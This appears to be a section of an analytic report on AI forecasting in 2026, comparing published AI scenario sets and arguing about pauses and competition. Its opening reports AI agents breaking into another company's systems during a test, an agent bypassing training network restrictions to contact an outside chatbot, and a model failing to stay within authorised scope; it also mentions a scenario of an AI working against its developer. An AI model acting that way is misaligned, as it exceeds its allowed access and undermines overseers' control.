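Every claim about new abilities depends on developers continuing to build stronger models, and in 2026 some developers paused. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The company paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold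 until 28 August.

On 20 September an agent in another training run bypassed the network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported that month. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports", September 2026).

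Others wanted the industry to slow down together. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed outside evaluators inside each company, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI. On 29 September, six technology companies signed an agreement at the White House that covers internal controls and outside auditors, but nobody can enforce it.

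These events show that people can interrupt the trend, but so far they have delayed it by weeks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks after the news that it had shelved GPT-6.1. In the meantime, Claude Fable 5.2 passed GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's index. When one company stops, the best available model keeps improving as long as a close rival continues. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors (Semafor, "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development").

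A pause by every leading American developer would have a larger effect, but open-weight developers might catch up after about four to seven months. They might then take the lead, or they might slow down too because they would have no stronger models to learn from. Planners have no past case to judge this by. A pause could not take back abilities that developers had already released, so it would weaken the claims about price and open weights less than the claims about new records.

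The table sorts claims for the end of 2027, as of late November 2026.

| Claim | Verdict | Signpost |
|---|---|---|
| The best ECI score is at least 5 points above GPT-6 Astra's | Conditional on one leading developer continuing; close to predetermined | Several leading developers pause for months |
| It is at least 18 points above | Open | Gains in the next two half-years |
| A model has a task time horizon of 160 hours | Open, and nobody can measure it yet | METR publishes longer tasks |
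| A model as good as GPT-6 Astra costs a tenth as much per task | Conditional on no chip shortage; close to predetermined | Price rises for existing models |
| An open-weight model matches GPT-6 Astra | Conditional on the release of weights | A leading Chinese developer keeps its best model closed |
| AI research by AI has clearly raised the pace | Open | Half-yearly ECI gains above 12 points |
| AI matches professionals in almost every desk job | Open | Sustained effects on output, not only on benchmarks |

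## What published AI scenarios hold fixed and what they vary

Governments, companies and research groups have published many AI scenarios, most of which extend to 2030. A planner who uses a published set also adopts its writers' decisions about what to hold fixed across the scenarios. Writers rarely list those decisions, so the planner has to compare the scenarios to find them.

### Four sets of scenarios

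The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) has written two sets of AI scenarios: *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), which it prepared in 2023, and *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). For the first, it chose five critical uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes, which makes 32 combinations. It tested each outcome against every other and removed the implausible combinations, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they thought most varied and informative. The planners at Shell Française had kept all their combinations.

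GO-Science's 2026 scenario set has six "critical uncertainties", each scored from 1 to 5: how capable AI becomes, who controls it and can use it, how secure it is, how widely people adopt it, how many workers it displaces, and how far countries cooperate. The set has no list of predetermined elements. The nearest equivalent is a list of seven findings that recur in most or all of the scenarios.

The OECD paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) varies little except AI capability. In its four scenarios, progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities because they found the evidence too weak to rule out any of the four.

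*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, follows a single story until late 2027. The leading American developer then finds signs that its newest AI is working against it. In one ending the company races on, and in the other it slows down.

Shell's *The 2025 Energy Security Scenarios* (2025) examines how AI would affect energy. AI drives rapid economic growth in "Surge", while worries about trade and national security hold technology back in "Archipelagos". "Horizon" works backwards from the goal of net-zero emissions by 2050.

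| Set | Held fixed | Varied | Main reasons | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GO-Science | Capability rises; the US and China compete; the UK government does not intervene | Six critical uncertainties | Research and expert workshops | The 2026 set kept the uncertainties but raised the minimum capability |
| Hobbs and colleagues | Robots lag behind people in most roles | Capability, from a plateau to beyond human level | No path could be excluded | The plateau is already too low for software tasks |
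| *AI 2027* | Rapid progress until late 2027 | Whether the leading developer slows down | Trends in computing power and AI ability | Progress reached about 65% of the forecast pace in 2025 |
| Shell | AI arrives; gas supply to 2030; net zero in the end | How governments receive AI; speed of the energy transition | Projects under way; slow change in energy systems | Shell kept the gas figure but raised its highest warming figure |

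### Is growth in capability fixed or open?

The scenario sets disagree most about AI capability. Hobbs and colleagues think AI could be no better in 2030 than in late 2025. GO-Science's lowest score still means systems "substantially more capable" than those of mid-2026. The World Economic Forum's *Here are four ways AI and talent trends could reshape jobs* (2026) uses two variables, AI progress and workforce readiness. The scenarios in *The future of AI*, from the European think tank CFG, range from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion.

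By contrast, when Britain's health department adapted GO-Science's scenarios, it treated high capability "as a baseline assumption rather than a variable" and dropped the two scenarios in which progress slows.

Much of the disagreement disappears once planners split "capability" into three claims about 2030:

- **The best AI will be at least as capable as in late 2025.** This is predetermined. In the stalled scenario, AI does tasks that take people hours. METR had already measured a time horizon of at least 16 hours by March 2026, and nobody can recall open-weight models that people have downloaded. Progress could still stall, but it would stall at a higher level.
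- **It will be clearly more capable than in mid-2026.** This is conditional on at least one leading developer continuing, and close to predetermined. The top score on Epoch AI's index was still rising in September. GO-Science gives no threshold for "substantially", however, so nobody could say exactly when its minimum had been reached.
- **It will match most people at most cognitive tasks.** This is open, since forecasts for broadly human-level AI run from 2028 to 2050.

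The health department held the third claim fixed because, in its view, the strategic question for health care is how the country deploys advanced AI, "not whether advanced AI will exist". That explains why the department is less interested in whether advanced AI will exist, but it is not evidence that the answer is settled.

The assumption matters little for decisions that would be the same either way, such as putting patient records into a common format, but it matters more for training staff. Suppose a health service would lose 40 units if it trained fewer doctors to read scans and AI fell short, and 10 units if it kept training them and AI could do the job. It should cut places only if it is more than 40/(40 + 10), or 80%, sure that AI will be able to do the job. Nobody can justify that much confidence about 2030, so planners need a scenario with slower progress to make this decision.

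Scenario names can also mislead. GO-Science reports that the time horizon on software tasks rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, which is 7.5 doublings in 23 months, or one every three months. Its annex gives a doubling time of seven months. In its middle path, where progress "continues", AI in 2030 completes tasks that take a person a month or longer. A working month of 160 hours is 3.7 doublings beyond 12 hours, so even at the slower rate, AI would reach that length in spring 2028.

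On METR's measure, progress labelled "continued" could be a marked slowdown. GO-Science can fairly answer that METR tests software tasks at a 50% success rate, while the GO-Science scenarios cover much messier work. But planners should ignore the label and read what AI can do in each scenario.

### How the sets have aged

GO-Science reviewed its 2023 uncertainties before writing the new set and decided they still covered the main questions. The range of outcomes had become outdated much faster. In "AI Disappoints", the slowest of the first five scenarios, AI had improved only somewhat since the early 2020s. GO-Science replaced it with "Slow Burn", in which AI writes nearly all code by 2030. Another early scenario, "AI Wild West", scored 3 for capability, while its successor scores 1. GO-Science had written the first set quickly for a summit in November 2023 and warned that parts of it might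 soon look dated.

The new set may have a similar problem with security. Slow Burn scores 4 out of 5, and its worst accidents include AI agents deleting emails or documents. A month after GO-Science published it, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Developers could still fix such weaknesses by 2030, but they start from a worse position than the scenario suggests.

GO-Science's 2026 set also has no scenario that combines very capable AI with low adoption. The 2023 set had one, which scored 5 for capability, the highest score, and only 2 for use. The 2026 set merges it into "Take-Off", in which companies adopt AI quickly. GO-Science admits that it generally assumes more capable AI will be used more, and that the reverse is possible. McKinsey found a gap between the use of AI agents and their effect on profit, which is a reason to restore the combination.

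*AI 2027*'s self-assessment found that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the forecast pace, and its July 2026 follow-up note put the pace at "more like 75%". At 75% of the forecast pace, an event the scenario places in December 2027, 32 months after publication, would take 43 months and arrive in November 2028. At 65%, it would take 49 months and arrive in May 2029.

This calculation is rough because progress in the story speeds up as AI takes over AI research. If that happened, the delay could shrink, and if it didn't, the later events might not follow at all. The grades support the forecast's direction and general speed, but they cover only the part of the story before the speed-up. The format also makes the early events look more certain than the writers claimed. Both endings share everything up to late 2027, so preparing for both does not prepare a reader for a slower 2026.

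Shell had good reason to hold one element fixed. In all three of its scenarios, supplies of liquefied natural gas reach about 550 million tonnes a year by 2030 and then diverge. Baystreet.ca's *Shell Sees LNG Boom Through 2030* quotes the company's explanation that project timelines determine the figure until about then. Much of the growth comes from projects under way in Qatar and the United States. The figure still depends on Qatar's tankers being able to pass through the Strait of Hormuz. Shell's *The 2026 Energy Security Scenarios* (2026) kept both the figure and the date after which the scenarios diverge.

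Shell's claim about the climate is much looser. In a blog post on the 2025 set, Shell (2025) argued that the world would reach net-zero emissions, with only the timing in question, and that warming was unlikely to exceed 2–2.5°C. The slowest scenario, Archipelagos, then had 2.2°C of warming by 2100. A year later Shell raised this to 2.5°C, the top of its range, because of economic difficulties and unresolved conflicts. Like TINA in the 1990s, the net-zero claim is hard to disprove, because it has no date and so is compatible with almost any bad news.

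Böhme (2025), in *Energy scenarios in the age of AI*, warns that Shell's scenarios reflect its own preferences about what is plausible and worth investing in. The claim that every scenario needs continued investment in oil and gas may be one such preference. Shell's explanation for it is that output from existing fields falls two to three times as fast as demand might. If demand fell by 2% a year and output by 5%, after ten years demand would be at 82% of today's level and output at 60%. That gap supports some new investment, but not necessarily the present $600 billion a year.

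### What the sets share without saying so

Robots lag behind other kinds of AI in both the OECD and the GO-Science scenarios, even in those where AI advances fastest. Neither organisation calls this predetermined, but a planner who used both sets would never test a plan against a sudden advance in robotics. The agreement is also weaker evidence that robots will lag than it seems, because the two sets may not be independent. Hamish Hobbs, who drafted the OECD paper, is among the experts GO-Science thanks for review or advice, and both papers describe the robots of 2030 in the same words.

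Some shared findings don't hold in every scenario. GO-Science expects a few companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI, but in its "Open Frontier" scenario many companies and countries compete at that level. Planners should therefore treat the number of leading developers as uncertain.

GO-Science leaves new British policy out of its scenarios so that departments can test their own. In its first set, it called government inaction implausible, so the omission is a convenience rather than a forecast. When it explains the economics of the scenarios, it goes further and assumes that neither regulation nor a public backlash prevents them.

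In two of its scenarios, AI progress slows because of shortages of chips and data, the limits of current methods, or a conflict that disrupts supplies, not because developers or governments decide to slow it. Of the four sets, only *AI 2027* builds its scenarios around that decision.

### Does competition make an AI race inevitable?

One argument for leaving the choice out is that competition removes it. A company or country that holds back will lose to one that doesn't, so someone will always continue. Anthropic reasoned partly this way in 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause if safeguards were inadequate. Ordinary businesses face similar pressure in GO-Science's high-adoption scenarios, where firms that use AI heavily outcompete slower ones and some accept legal risks to start early. GO-Science calls the assumptions behind these scenarios highly uncertain.

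Nils Gilman, a historian, argues that people should study possible futures with the methods historians use on the past. One reader of his newsletter describes an OpenAI researcher's claim that organisations that give AI more control will inevitably beat those that don't. The reader calls this "competitive dynamics as destiny" and responds by citing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, factory laws and antitrust, none of which had to happen.

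An invented example shows the assumptions behind the argument from competition. Two developers each decide whether to slow down or race, and the table gives the first developer's payoff.

| | The other slows down | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 6 | 0 |
| Race | 8 | 2 |

Each developer gets 2 more by racing than by slowing down, whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 each, though they would get 6 each if both slowed down. If a regulator imposes a fine of 3 for racing, a developer that races gets 5 or −1, 1 less than by slowing down in either case, so both slow down. If instead accidents cut the payoff for racing alone from 8 to 5, each developer prefers to slow down as long as it trusts the other to do so. Competition therefore makes a race inevitable only if winning is valuable enough and nobody can change the payoffs.

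The reader's three examples differ on this point. Britain's Factory Act of 1833 limited children's working hours in textile mills and created inspectors, so a mill owner who obeyed knew that rivals faced the same rule. The Act plays the same role as the fine in the example, and it is a good precedent for companies within one country. Antitrust law is a poorer precedent because breaking up a dominant company can add competitors to a race.

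The nuclear treaty bears on competition between states. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and only nine have them today. The treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, is part of the reason, along with American promises to defend allies. But it mainly kept new countries from getting the weapons. The combined American and Soviet stockpile kept growing until the mid-1980s, so the treaty is better evidence that governments can limit the spread of a technology than that they can restrain the countries already ahead.

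These examples were also chosen because restraint worked. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and then tested a weapon in 2006. AI could bring private companies far more profit than nuclear weapons did, which makes restraint harder. But very few companies can train the most advanced models, and the data centres they need are visible from satellites.

Another contributor to the discussion calls technological determinism "largely wrong in the short run" but largely right in the long run, because somebody will eventually exploit whatever a technology makes possible. If so, planners looking only a few years ahead can't rely on it. A five-year delay might matter little in the long run, but it would determine whether a government had time to write rules or retrain workers.

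To classify the argument, planners need a claim with a date, for example that developers in both the United States and China will train more capable models than today's by the end of 2028. The two governments could prevent this by law or agreement before then, so it isn't predetermined. Neither seems likely to at present, so the claim is conditional on their not doing so. The broader claim that no developer will ever hold back is already false, because OpenAI paused some of its training for short periods in 2026.

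Planners who use GO-Science's scenarios can add the missing case without writing a new one. GO-Science suggests testing plans against shocks, such as every country unexpectedly supporting the same AI safety standards. A department could test its plans in the same way against a two-year halt in American and Chinese AI training, much as Shell's planners used their phantom scenarios, and see which plans would lose money.
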